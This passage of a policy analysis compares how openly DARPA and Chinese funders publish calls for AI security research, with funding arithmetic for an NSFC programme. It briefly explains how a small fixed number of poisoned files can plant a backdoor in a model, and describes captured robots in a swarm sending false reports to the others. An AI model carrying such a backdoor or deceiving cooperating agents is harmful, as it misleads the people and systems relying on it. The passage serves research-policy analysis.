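The report explains why each problem is hard. For poisoning, it notes that a small, constant number of altered files may be enough to plant a backdoor, however large the dataset is. If 500 files were enough, they would make up 0.05% of a million-file dataset but only 0.00005% of a billion-file one, so checking random samples would become hopeless. The report therefore calls for ways to limit how much any suspect data can influence the model, and for tests that reveal a backdoor even when nobody can find the files that caused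 it.

The challenge on groups of agents goes further than the closest known Chinese topic, the swarm laboratory's project on robots that keep cooperating under jamming, because it involves captured robots that send false messages. Jamming silences a robot or garbles its messages, but a captured robot can send a clear message saying it has searched a room it never entered, and the others have to detect that the message is false.

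The report makes all this public without naming a weapon or the accuracy it needs. It also describes how the challenges came about, including a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA and its partners plan to revise the list every six months. According to NSF, they asked universities to describe their capabilities by 22 June and planned a forum, run by a nonprofit, to fund and manage the projects. But the report contains no budget, so it can't be used to estimate American spending.

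### A Chinese civilian call with a price

The National Natural Science Foundation, a Chinese civilian funder, was more open about money than *AI Forge*. In late 2024 it invited proposals for a special program on data science and AI, much of it devoted to generative models. Its guide, *"数据科学与人工智能前沿探索"专项项目申请指南*, gives a total of 35 million yuan (about $4.8 million) in direct costs. The foundation planned to fund 10 to 15 projects from January 2025 to December 2026, at an average of 2–3 million yuan each. Ten projects would have averaged 3.5 million yuan, which is above that range, so the foundation presumably expected to fund at least 12.

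Three of the guide's 12 research directions come under "AI governance and 安全". The first is about judging whether people can trust AI agents. It includes risks to agents that work together and calls for "transfer attacks", which researchers develop on one model and then use on another. The second is about why models are inherently fragile, how to detect abnormal behaviour, and how to prove who owns a model. The third includes red-teaming and large-model alignment, which means getting a model to behave in line with human values and intentions.

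If the money were spread evenly over the 12 directions, these three would receive 8.75 million yuan. The guide doesn't specify an even split, and applicants didn't have to cover everything in a direction, so the true figure could be quite different. Even so, the guide is a better basis for an estimate than anything public from the CMC. It lists the subjects, the total funding, the likely number of grants, the dates and three telephone numbers for questions.

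The foundation's call isn't military funding, but like the National Key R&D Program's 2022 draft guide, it suggests that something other than the subject keeps CMC topics secret. If the sensitive part is the sensor or the weapon, a military funder can leave out those details and still tell universities what it needs, as *AI Forge* shows.

American openness has limits too. According to GrantExec, a website that summarises funding opportunities, SABER is for American organisations that can handle classified information. This makes sense because a successful test would produce a list of ways to fool American vehicles and aircraft, which DARPA is unlikely to publish. Other American AI security programs may be classified from the start, in which case even their titles could be secret.

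The published calls show that DARPA asks for this kind of research far more openly than the CMC does, but not that the United States funds more of it. Comparing the funding would require both countries' classified budgets, or at least a reliable estimate of how much of each country's spending is missing from the public record.
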